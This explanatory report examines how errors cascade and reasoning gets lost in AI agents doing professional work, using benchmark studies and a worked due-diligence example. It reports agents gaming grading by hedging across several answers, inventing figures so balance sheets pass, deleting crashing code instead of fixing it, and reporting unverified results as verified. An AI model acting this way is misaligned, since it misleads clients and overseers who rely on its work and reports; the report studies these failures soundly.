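# How checkpoints control errors and keep reasoning visible in AI agents doing professional work

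## AI agents in professional work and what a checkpoint is

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a task, uses tools, reads the results and decides the next step, without a person prompting it in between. Agents now work in law, accounting, audit, consulting and banking, where they search client files, build financial models and draft documents. This work takes much longer than answering a single chatbot question, so an early mistake can carry through everything that follows, and the reasons behind the result may be lost by the time a person reads it. One remedy is a checkpoint, a planned point at which a person or an automated check must approve the work before it continues.

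### How an agent works

When someone asks a chatbot a question, they read the answer before deciding what to do with it. In an agent, the model often replies with an instruction instead of an answer, such as to open a spreadsheet, search emails or run a calculation. Software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model. The model then bases its next instruction on that result, without a person reading it first.

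Engineers call this software the harness. It gives the model its context, calls the tools and determines when a run stops. A run is one attempt at a task, from the brief (the agreed statement of the task, its limits and what counts as done) to the finished work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on banking, consulting and law tasks, describes a fairly typical harness. At each step the agent observes the current state, reasons about the next action and calls one or more tools. It starts with only the tools for finding other tools and writing a to-do list. The run ends when the model makes an explicit "final answer" call. A run that passes 250 steps without one counts as a failure, because by that point the agent was typically stuck in a loop. The eight models in the study averaged between 19 and 92 steps per task.

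The model's only record of the run is the text that the harness gives it at each step. Its context window is the most text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, that model, new in November 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens. Long runs still approach the limit, because every file the agent opens and every result it gets back adds more text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls choosing what goes into the window "context engineering". The APEX-Agents harness does this by a fixed rule, summarising the history and keeping the last ten messages when the window is 70% full. If the summary leaves out why the agent treated a figure in a certain way, the model no longer has access to that reason.

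Harnesses also become outdated as models improve, because they contain fixes that assume a model cannot do certain things alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. A firm that puts a new model into an old harness has changed its process, and the results of earlier tests may no longer apply.

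Very little of this reaches the person who receives the answer. In the runs that Vidgen and colleagues recorded, GPT-5.2 wrote an average of about 33,000 tokens per task, and the final answer made up 330 of them, or about one per cent.

### What professional deliverables have in common

A deliverable is the finished work that leaves the firm, such as a report, a filing or a set of accounts. Most deliverables take many interdependent steps to produce, even when the result is a single number. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must calculate a listed company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings per share from a particular set of annual accounts. It has to find the right model and accounts in a project folder, take the right figure from each, and divide. If it uses the previous year's earnings by mistake, the answer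 will still have two decimal places and look just as plausible.

The client relies on the deliverable when it signs a contract or pays a price. It pays the firm so that it does not have to redo the work, and it usually cannot see how a figure was produced.

A named person, such as a partner or an auditor, signs work that other people largely carried out, and professional duties attach to that person whatever tools the team used. Firms have long managed this by having senior staff review junior staff. The 77 management consultants whom Vidgen and colleagues surveyed spent 8.3% of their core working time on staff feedback and review. Agents are harder to review this way. A partner can ask a junior the next morning why she counted a gain as ordinary profit, but once an agent's run is over, the partner has only whatever record the harness kept.

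### How well agents do the work

APEX-Agents is the most direct measure of agents on tasks of this kind, though its figures need careful interpretation. It is run by Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with professional experts. To build the original version, teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers took roles such as partner and associate and each team spent five to ten days on a realistic client project, producing the emails, spreadsheets and reports such a project would generate. The experts then wrote 480 tasks set in 33 of the resulting project folders, which averaged 166 files each. They estimated that a professional would need 1.8 hours for a typical task.

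The experts also wrote pass-or-fail criteria for each task, about four on average. A judge (a model that assesses another model's work) marks each criterion. The main measure, Pass@1, is the probability that an agent meets every criterion in a single attempt. In January 2026 the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 23.0%.

Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on every task, which let them separate ability from consistency. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, the highest share of any agent. No agent passed more than 13.4% of tasks on all eight attempts. The second figure is more relevant to a client, who receives the result of one run and cannot pick the best of eight.

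Scores have risen a great deal since then, but the test has changed too.

| When | Version | Leading agent | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Original, 480 tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| Before version 1.1 | Original | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| 8 September 2026 | 1.1, 240 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| 22 November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

The 49.6% figure comes from Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*. Scores from that period may be too high for some models. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that in early July Mercor discovered models were gaining marks by hedging. They gave several answers to tasks that had only one, and the judge passed them if any answer was right. Version 1.1 uses a new judge that gives zero for any criterion on which the model hedges. It also has fewer tasks,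 80 for each profession. Mercor's experts audited these three times and added missing information to the project files so that each task has one correct answer. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The rise from 24.0% to 84.2% therefore reflects both better agents and a clearer test, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. The rise from 68.6% to 84.2% is easier to interpret because both scores are from version 1.1.

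The latest figure, 84.2%, is almost certainly a Pass@1 score, although Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives it without a metric. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* labels the leaderboard figures Pass@1, and its 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon matches that model's figure in the November ranking. However, the FAQ in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says the leaderboard is ranked by mean score, which is the average share of criteria met. Mean score gives credit for partly correct work, so it can be much higher than Pass@1. In January, Gemini 3 Flash had a mean score of 39.5% and a Pass@1 of 24.0%. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, the company runs each task three times and combines the results into one Pass@1 figure, without picking the best run.

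Mercor has a commercial interest in its benchmark. It sells expert-written training data and custom evaluations to companies that build AI systems, so it gains when developers compete on the benchmark. Little outside evidence confirms its scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a separate implementation called the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, where Qwen4 Max ranked first in late November 2026 with 59.1%. This does not contradict Mercor's 84.2%, since the two leaderboards have different models at the top and the separate implementation cites the original paper. The only useful comparison is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 47.1% with Artificial Analysis and 49.6% with Mercor. The similar scores are mildly reassuring about Mercor's scoring of the original version, but they do not verify version 1.1.

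A larger doubt about Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* is that 206 of its 240 tasks require a text answer and only 34 require a file such as a spreadsheet or document. On Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks from the legal software company Harvey, agents must produce finished documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. Gemini 4 Argon leads the law section of APEX-Agents with 76.7% and also leads Harvey LAB in Mercor's own ranking, with 27.4%. The two differ in task difficulty and grading, but a firm that wants to know whether an agent can produce a document for a client should give the lower figure at least as much weight.

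Agents also remain inconsistent. In September, Bennett and colleagues examined four runs per task and found that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, passed all four on 56.3% of tasks. Part of the variation came from whether the agent searched the project's emails and files for the conventions it needed. In some tasks, a model found them in one run and never searched for them in another. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the communications in only about 15% of runs, although they scored considerably higher when they did.

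The instructions in the original test also said that agents could not ask for help or clarification. Its scores therefore measure how agents perform with no human checkpoint between the brief and the answer. Few firms would choose that arrangement for work that a partner has to sign.

### A due-diligence report in twenty steps

In a hypothetical case, a buyer considering buying a company commissions a due-diligence report, an investigation of the company's finances before the deal. The firm it hires gives the work to an agent, which completes it in 20 steps.

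| Steps | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Settle the brief and write the plan |
| 3–7 | Extract data from the company's records |
| 8–12 | Adjust the earnings |
| 13–16 | Build the valuation |
| 17–20 | Draft the report and send it |

At step 4, the agent finds a one-off gain of 1.2 million, such as a company makes by selling a building, and mistakenly records it as recurring profit. This matters because the buyer is paying for profits that will recur each year. In steps 8 to 12, the agent is supposed to remove items that will not recur. But it works from the table it made earlier, which labels the gain "recurring", so it leaves the gain in.

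The valuation multiplies adjusted annual earnings by 8. If the true recurring earnings are E, the correct value is 8 × E, but the agent calculates 8 × (E + 1.2 million). Every calculation after step 4 is correct, but the client still receives a price that is 9.6 million too high, whatever the value of E.

### Root errors, cascade errors and the thread of reasoning

The mistake at step 4 is a root error, meaning that it does not follow from an earlier mistake. The inflated earnings, the valuation and the figure in the draft are cascade errors, because they follow from a mistake earlier in the same run. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data analyses, counts a step as a cascade error only if it uses the faulty result, contains no obvious new mistake, and would probably be put right by correcting the earlier result. The valuation meets all three conditions. If the agent had also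 multiplied by 9 at step 14 when the brief specified 8, that would have been a second root error, and correcting the gain would not have removed it.

Researchers often look for something narrower, the "root cause" of a failed run. *PIVOT* (2026) defines it as the earliest decision at which a different choice would plausibly have led to a correct outcome. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) looks for the earliest error that led directly to the wrong conclusion, excluding errors that the agent noticed and corrected. Separating corrected errors from uncorrected ones is useful when assessing a run. If the agent had returned to the accounts at step 9 and relabelled the gain, step 4 would still contain an error, but it would not have harmed the client.

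Some failures don't fit this scheme. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent had to get the location of some code from a colleague over the company chat, copy the code and start a server. For its last 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing copied. No single step was a familiar kind of model error, so a reviewer who checked the steps one at a time might well have approved each of them.

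To find a root error, someone has to work back from the result along the thread of reasoning, which is the chain of links from sources and assumptions, through intermediate decisions, to the conclusion. In the due-diligence case, the thread runs from a page in the company's accounts, through the decision to count the gain as recurring, to the adjusted earnings and then the price. With only the report, a reviewer can check the multiplication, which is correct, but needs the whole thread to trace the price back to that page and see the problem. Without a method for locating the error, practitioners can read the full record of the run (its trajectory, in the research literature) or run the agent again, but *PIVOT* warns that a blind second run tends to reproduce the same errors.

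### Checkpoints and save points

A checkpoint in the due-diligence case might come after step 7. The agent stops, an accountant compares the extracted figures with the company's records, and the earnings adjustments begin only once she has approved the figures. A review counts as a checkpoint only if it can stop the work. If the accountant receives a copy of the figures while the agent carries on to step 8, she may still find the mistake, but her review is not a checkpoint.

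Checkpointing has a different meaning in computer science research on fault-tolerant systems, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* draws on. There it means storing a copy of a system's state so that the system can return to it after a failure. "Save point" is a clearer name for such a copy. A save point involves no judgement about the work, because software can store one after every step without anyone reading the work.

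Confusing the two is risky because a save point also preserves mistakes. If the firm discovers the error at step 18 and returns the agent to a copy from step 10, the 1.2 million is still in the earnings, and the agent will build the same valuation again. The copy from step 3 doesn't contain the error, but the firm can't know that until someone traces the error to step 4.

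## How an early error spreads through a run

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will often make at least one in a long run. As a first estimate, if each step is right with probability p, all n steps are right with probability p^n. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would finish the 20-step due-diligence report without an error 67% of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). At 95% per step, the figure drops to 36%.

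### The compounding formula and its limits

| Accuracy per step | Error-free runs of 20 steps | Error-free runs of 92 steps | Length at which half of runs contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 40% | 69 steps |
| 98% | 67% | 16% | 35 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 1% | 14 steps |

The 92-step column matches the longest average run among the eight models in the original APEX-Agents study. The last column rearranges a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The length H at which the success rate falls to s is ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up to a whole step. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% makes little difference on a short test, but it roughly doubles the length of task that an agent can complete half the time.

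The formula assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state explicitly, that every step has the same chance of being right, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never corrects a mistake, so a single error fails the task. Real agents break both assumptions. Their errors cluster and become more frequent as a run goes on, but the agents also correct some of those errors. The formula can therefore underestimate or overestimate an agent's chance of success, depending on the work and on where the value of p came from.

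The number of steps is also hard to estimate. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define the length of a task as the fewest actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. An agent that keeps failing at one part of a simple task might take 50 actions, but the task is still short. A firm that estimates n from its records of earlier runs will count some steps that the agent took only because it had already made an error.

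Wang and colleagues also lengthened tasks in a controlled way and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate. A model categorized the failures, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 40 runs. If long tasks produce a different mix of mistakes, a value of p measured on short tasks will be a poor estimate for long ones.

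### What happens after the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how errors spread. It covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 of agents operating a computer through a text terminal, 565 of agents repairing software, and 102 of agents analysing biological data. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps, and the biology runs averaged 10.

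Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled their disagreements. They counted a step as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and took the task away from any path that could still solve it. The second condition matters because many decisions look foolish only once the result is known.

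The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of these runs. In 38.5% of the 1,122, its written reasoning never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. Agents that noticed a mistake usually did so because the computer had returned an error message. When nothing had visibly failed, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

In another 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures, the annotators could not identify a decisive mistake. These runs resemble the one in the previous section in which the agent spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The compounding formula does not account for them because it counts any run without a wrong step as a success.

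Rahman and colleagues then measured how one wrong step affects the next.

| Type of work | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% | 13.7 |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 10.9 |

This pattern could arise because the agent builds on a faulty result, repeats a command that has already failed, or has reached a difficult part of the task. The ratios combine all of these, so they don't show that one mistake causes the next.

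An average error rate is misleading because errors cluster. About 10.9% of all steps in the computer-use runs were wrong. If errors were independent, only about 10% of 20-step runs would be free of them (0.891^20). But a correct step was followed by another correct step 94.7% of the time, which raises the estimate to about 34% (0.947^20). The runs that did go wrong had about 7.5 wrong steps each.

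Many of these wrong steps are cascade errors. In the first third of failed runs, 58% of mistakes were root errors. The share fell to 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. A model classified the mistakes, and a second model agreed only moderately well, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. New mistakes still occurred in the last third, so even an agent that repaired its first error perfectly would need checking later on.

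The most common mistakes are also poor clues to why a run failed. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of them were root errors. Reasoning errors, such as false assumptions, were far less common, but 69% of them were root errors. Someone reading a failed run will mostly see the agent struggling with the consequences of an assumption it made several steps earlier.

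### Why feedback changes recovery

The estimated success rate for the 20-step report is higher if some runs recover from their errors. With 98% accuracy per step, 33% of runs contain an error. If 30.5% of those recover, the success rate rises from 67% to about 77%. But the recovery rate comes from software, computer use and science, so the 77% is an illustration rather than a prediction for due-diligence reports.

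The result depends heavily on the type of work. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents solved the task in 72% of runs where they had made a mistake, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. With those rates, the same calculation gives a success rate of 91% for software agents and 73% for computer-use agents.

They attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. When a software agent changes code, it can run tests. A failing test returns a message that often points to the faulty line, and a passing test after another edit confirms the repair. The agent therefore doesn't have to find the flaw in its own thinking, and in 76% of cases the software agents overlooked the mistake when reasoning. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but they had less feedback on whether they had fixed it.

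Within each type of work, agents that noticed their first mistake recovered about as often as those that did not, with rates differing by at most two percentage points. A firm therefore has little reason to be reassured when an agent writes "I may have made an error here" and carries on.

These results on recovery are less certain than the rest of the study. Rahman and colleagues call them "directional" because they come from smaller samples, and describe further analysis of recovery as pending. They count every run that passed the final test as recovered, including runs in which the mistake turned out not to matter. They also compared different kinds of work rather than varying the feedback on a single task, so some other difference between software and computer use could explain part of the gap.

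Still, the explanation is plausible and worrying for professional work. A spreadsheet shows an error if a formula refers to a missing cell, but it adds up a misclassified gain like any other figure. There is no equivalent of a software test for whether a profit will recur. An accountant who compares the gain with the company's records can supply that feedback, but only if the process gives her a chance.

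The last step of a run usually doesn't reveal an earlier error either. In about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own. The due-diligence agent's last step, sending a well-formatted report to the right client, would also count as correct.

### Where errors start and why agents miss the evidence

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a smaller study published in November 2026, examines how far back a failure begins. A model read the complete records of 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents share a task. Most of the tasks were research questions. The model traced each failure back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run.

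In the 88 runs where position could be measured consistently, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a 20-step run, that would be a mistake at about step 4 that surfaces about 13 steps later. The due-diligence error is close to typical by this measure.

In other kinds of work, the first mistake can come later. In the failed software runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for their benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 14, and the median run was 23 steps long. In computer use, it came at step 7, with a median run of 24 steps. The studies also define the starting point differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* counts a wrong belief as soon as it enters a plan, whereas Rahman and colleagues count an error only when a decision changes something. It is reasonable to check the early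 steps, but the evidence does not support checking only those.

In 42% of the runs, the agent had enough information but made a wrong decision. In 26% it made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out. In another 11% it misread or dropped something it had seen. Symptoms tended to appear later after misreadings than after inventions, at a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5. The misreading figure comes from only ten runs, but misreadings are the type closest to the due-diligence error, in which the agent has the accounts and draws the wrong conclusion.

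In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the mistaken belief before the failure appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41, the evidence was part of an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The last two groups make up 88% of the 68 runs.

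Agents, tools or checkers flagged a problem in 29 runs. The agents usually responded by trying again or making a new plan, but none of the responses fully removed the faulty information. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the problem, and the same problem came back in a different form.

The study has serious limits. A Claude model made all the annotations, and the researchers have not measured how well they agree with human annotations. People had already marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs, which allows a partial check. The model's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases. No run changed a shared or outside system, so the results can't show what happens when an agent's mistake reaches a client's ledger or a regulator.

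The sample also contains only failed runs. If an agent had read the contradicting evidence and corrected itself, its run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The 88% therefore applies only to failed runs and is not the chance that an agent will ignore a warning.

### Self-conditioning

An agent can also become more likely to make new mistakes because it can see its old ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training, much of which consists of predicting what text is likely to come next, and after a passage full of errors, more errors are likely.

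One experiment used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between -99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

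The scoring separates self-conditioning from ordinary cascade errors by checking only whether the model updated its previous total correctly. Suppose the total should be 50, but the model has 40 because of an earlier mistake. If the next number is 5 and the model answers 45, the turn counts as correct. Only new mistakes lower the score, yet accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

Some of the fall could come from having more text to process. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which points to the length of the text as one cause. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they added errors, although the amount of text stayed the same. Larger models were better at the task overall, but size alone did not remove the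 effect.

Sinha and colleagues report that recent reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, were not affected by earlier mistakes in this task. These models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

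This is good evidence about adding numbers from a list, but it doesn't establish what happens in long professional tasks. Every turn of the adding task has one right answer, and the model has everything it needs to work it out. In a client project, an agent often uses its earlier work to decide what the right treatment is. If the due-diligence agent finds an insurance payout of 0.3 million at step 6, it might record the payout as recurring because it has already recorded the building gain that way. That would be a new root error, and it would add another 2.4 million to the valuation. The clustering that Rahman and colleagues found, in runs that included GPT-5, is consistent with earlier errors leading to new root errors, but it could equally come from cascade errors alone.

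Reasoning also does nothing by itself about an error the agent has already accepted, such as the one at step 4.

### Errors in accounts and financial models

Errors in bookkeeping carry forward because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances. Suppose an agent wrongly records a supplier's bill of 10,000 as equipment in January. Ignoring depreciation, the equipment balance will stay 10,000 too high until someone corrects it. If the supplier sends a bill for the same amount every month and the agent uses January's entry as a guide, the balance will be 120,000 too high by December.

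AccountingBench, an early test from 2025, has this structure. Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, used a year of financial data from a real business to test whether popular models could close its books. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* presented the outcome as a failure for the models. Those models are now old, so the result is little guide to current ability. The design is still useful because it tests whether an agent can handle the consequences of its own earlier entries, which separate questions cannot test. Newer models have related problems. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that a model may find a discrepancy early in a month-end close and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry.

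Investment banking adds the problem of keeping several files consistent. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks typical of junior bankers' work, such as building a valuation in Excel and presenting it in PowerPoint. The tasks took human bankers five hours on average and up to 21. Bankers wrote about 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, weighted by importance, and an automated judge marked the files. Its marks agreed with the bankers' 88.2% of the time, about as often as bankers agreed with each other.

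GPT-5.4, the best model in April 2026, failed nearly half of the criteria. It produced an acceptable result on 16% of tasks, with "acceptable" roughly meaning that the work needed light edits at most. On 13% of tasks, all three of its attempts were acceptable. Bankers who reviewed a selection of the models' work rated none of it ready to send as it was.

Two of the errors that Lau and colleagues describe show how differently a mistake can spread. In a presentation, one slide gave a company's revenue as $189.5 billion and the next gave $201.0 billion for the same measure. A careful reader could spot that without opening a spreadsheet. In a merger model, the agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from costs. Both treatments raise profit by the same amount if nothing else changes, so a reviewer who checked only the profit might find nothing wrong.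 Revenue growth, profit margins and any valuation based on revenue would be wrong.

The researchers also sorted GPT-5.4's failures by type. Faulty code and formulas accounted for 41%, reasoning errors for 27%, giving up on finding data for 18% and made-up figures for 13%. When a script crashed, the agent sometimes deleted the line that caused the crash without fixing the underlying problem. Lau and colleagues conclude that small errors can spread until the whole deliverable is invalid. Their examples support this, but the researchers counted failures by type and did not measure how far each one spread.

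*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks and compares the agents with people. Each of the 25 tasks requires building a complete financial model from scratch, using public filings. Experts graded the work on ten of the tasks, which had taken human professionals an average of 18.3 hours each.

| | Average score | Models that graders would rebuild from scratch | Average time |
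|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 1 of 10 | 18.3 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 2 of 10 | 0.97 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 6 of 10 | 0.71 hours |

GPT-5.4 scored higher than the human expert on three of the ten tasks, and ten tasks are too few to draw strong conclusions from a six-point gap. The number of spreadsheet models that needed a complete rebuild is better evidence of how errors spread. Claude Opus 4.6 earned well over half of the available marks, yet the graders thought most of its models would be quicker to rebuild than to correct. A mistake in a cell that thousands of others depend on takes far more work to fix than its share of the marks suggests.

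The agents also weakened the signals that might have exposed their errors. In a correct balance sheet, assets equal liabilities plus equity, so a mismatch shows an earlier error. This is one of the few checks in accounting that works like a software test. Krumdick and colleagues found that agents often made the two sides match by inserting implausible invented figures. This added a second error and left the first in place, even though the balance sheet now passed the check.

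Both agents also often typed in fixed numbers where the spreadsheet needed formulas. When somebody corrects an early figure, formulas update everything that depends on it, but fixed numbers stay wrong until a person finds and corrects each one.

Both benchmarks tested models from early 2026. Scores on APEX-Agents have risen sharply since then, and current models would probably do better on these tasks too. The ways errors spread are likely to change more slowly than the scores, because they depend partly on how accounts and spreadsheets work.

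### Following the error from step 4

These mechanisms can combine in the due-diligence case. Suppose the company's true recurring earnings are 6 million, and it is therefore worth 48 million at a multiple of 8.

| Steps | What the agent does | What a check at this point would find |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Records the 1.2 million gain as recurring profit | A note in the accounts describes the sale of a building |
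| 6 | Extracts the cash flow statement, which lists the money from the sale as an investment item | The cash flow statement contradicts the label from step 4 |
| 8–12 | Removes every item labelled "one-off" and reports earnings of 7.2 million | The adjustments match the labels |
| 13–16 | Multiplies 7.2 million by 8 and values the company at 57.6 million | The multiplication is correct |
| 17–20 | Writes that profits grew because trading improved, and sends the report | The text matches the figures |

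Step 6 is the agent's best chance to recover, because the contradicting evidence is in its context window and the mistake has not yet affected any calculation. But the agent's task at that step is to extract the cash flow statement. It gets no error message or other prompt to compare the statement with its earlier table, so it continues.

From step 8 onwards, checking the agent's work against itself becomes less and less useful. The earnings and the valuation are both 20% too high, so the valuation divided by the earnings is still exactly 8. An automated comparison of the report with the spreadsheet would show every figure matching. Finding the error now requires checking the figures against the company's own records, as a checkpoint after step 7 would have done.

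At step 17 the agent has to explain why profit rose, and it wrongly writes that trading improved. That sentence contains no number, so someone who later corrects the earnings may not think to change it. The buyer could then receive a report with the right price but a false account of how the business is doing.

A late discovery can also leave the work half corrected. Suppose the agent notices the sale while drafting and changes the earnings in the summary to 6 million, but the valuation is a fixed number in the spreadsheet and does not update. The report now gives earnings of 6 million, a multiple of 8 and a value of 57.6 million, although 6 million times 8 is 48 million. For the first time since step 7, a reader could find the problem from the report alone.

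## How agents lose the thread of their reasoning and how to keep it

At step 6 of the due-diligence case, the agent's context window contains the cash flow statement that contradicts its mistake. By step 17, when the agent has to explain why profit rose, the statement may no longer be there. The agent would then have the profit figure of 7.2 million but nothing to show why it includes the building gain.

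An agent can lose a reason when the text containing it drops out of the context window or when a summary omits it. It can also read something and never use it, pass on a conclusion without the reasons for it, or damage a document while editing it. Written notes guard against some of these losses, but the evidence for most kinds of notes is indirect.

### When the context window fills up

On a long enough run, the harness has to shorten the history. Some harnesses delete the oldest turns. A more common method is compaction, in which the harness replaces the original text with a summary written by a model. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes, the model then no longer receives anything the summary omitted. The firm may still have the full text in a log, but the agent isn't working from it.

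*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the trigger for compaction as ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the model's context window and α is a fraction that the harness's designers choose. The APEX-Agents harness uses α = 0.7, so with a window of 1 million tokens it would summarise the history at 700,000.

Models become less accurate as the text in the context window gets longer, even when everything they need is still there. Researchers call this context rot, and it is why designers don't wait until the window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported performance drops of 13.9% to 85%. That range is too wide to predict the loss on a particular job, but it means a document can be in the window and have little effect on the answer.

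Wang and colleagues use separate terms for the two problems in their study of long tasks. "Memory limitation" means that the text is no longer in the context window, as when an agent working with hundreds of database tables retains only part of the list. "Catastrophic forgetting" means that the text is still there but the agent ignores it. In one example, an agent proposed deleting an index in the payments section of a database, even though the user's instruction never to touch that section was still in the history. Saving the instruction to a file would solve the first problem, but in the second the agent already has the instruction and needs to be reminded of it.

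### What summaries leave out

A long run may need several compactions. As *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes the process, the harness produces each new summary from the previous summary and the work done since then. The new summary is then the agent's only record of that work, so a qualification from early in the run has to survive every later summary. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping it, independently of the others, its chance of surviving five would be 59% (0.9^5). The 90% is only an illustration, and real summaries probably preserve some kinds of information much less reliably than others.

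*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real sessions between users and software agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times more often than specifications of what to build. This happens because the agent can reread its files to recover the goal and its progress, but those instructions exist only in the conversation.

If the same holds for professional work, an agent would be fairly unlikely to lose the instruction "value the company at 8 times earnings", since the spreadsheet also contains the multiple. It would be much more likely to lose "do not count income as recurring unless it appears in earlier years". A partner who adds that rule in a message halfway through the run should assume the agent may lose it.

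To find such an omission, someone has to compare the summary with the original. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the summariser keeps whatever seems important at the time, which may not be what the agent needs later, and that its errors can't be detected from the summary alone. Very long histories make this worse. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), a model compressing 96,000 tokens at once produces short and inconsistent summaries.

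Researchers have proposed technical remedies. *Slipstream* checks summaries against the record of the run. *Beyond Compaction* has the agent annotate its work as it goes, so that the harness can choose which text to remove based on where it belongs in the work, instead of summarising everything in one pass. The paper claims that an agent can then run indefinitely without losing coherence. This is a strong claim, and a firm should see it tested on professional work before relying on it.

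### Findings that never reach the answer

Agents sometimes lose the thread while they still have everything they need, such as when an agent finds a discrepancy and then leaves it out of the journal entry. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in *APEX-Accounting*.

Their benchmark has 160 tasks in 10 simulated companies, each frozen at a month-end close. Forty-two accounting experts wrote the tasks and an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each. The agent receives a short request that doesn't list the files it needs, which average 7.5 per task. Nine models attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria, the highest share, but met all of a task's criteria in only 9.5% of attempts. A later leaderboard, in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, had a top score of 71.5% in late November 2026, but that version of the benchmark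 has 100 tasks, so the two top scores are not directly comparable.

To find out why agents failed, Benchek and colleagues worked with accountants on a taxonomy of failures with seven categories and 39 subclasses. A model then classified 74 low-scoring runs by the three best agents.

| Type of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning: faulty logic about non-numeric information | 22 |
| Reasoning: wrong method of filtering or combining data | 16 |
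| Reasoning: forgetting the information | 7 |
| Reasoning: other | 8 |
| Gathering information | 10 |
| Following instructions | 8 |
| Planning and reflection | 3 |

"Forgetting the information" is the closest match to a lost thread, where the agent reached a correct intermediate conclusion, then contradicted, abandoned or replaced it without new evidence. The seven cases are 9% of the total, and four of them came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample contains only low-scoring runs, so the 9% does not show how often this happens in ordinary runs.

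The narrow count probably understates the problem, because agents also lose track of their reasoning in failures that the classifier may have labeled differently. Benchek and colleagues repeatedly saw agents retrieve the right documents, often calculate the right intermediate values, and then use the wrong basis or source. Muse Spark 1.1, for example, calculated a correct cost allocation and then rescaled the weights.

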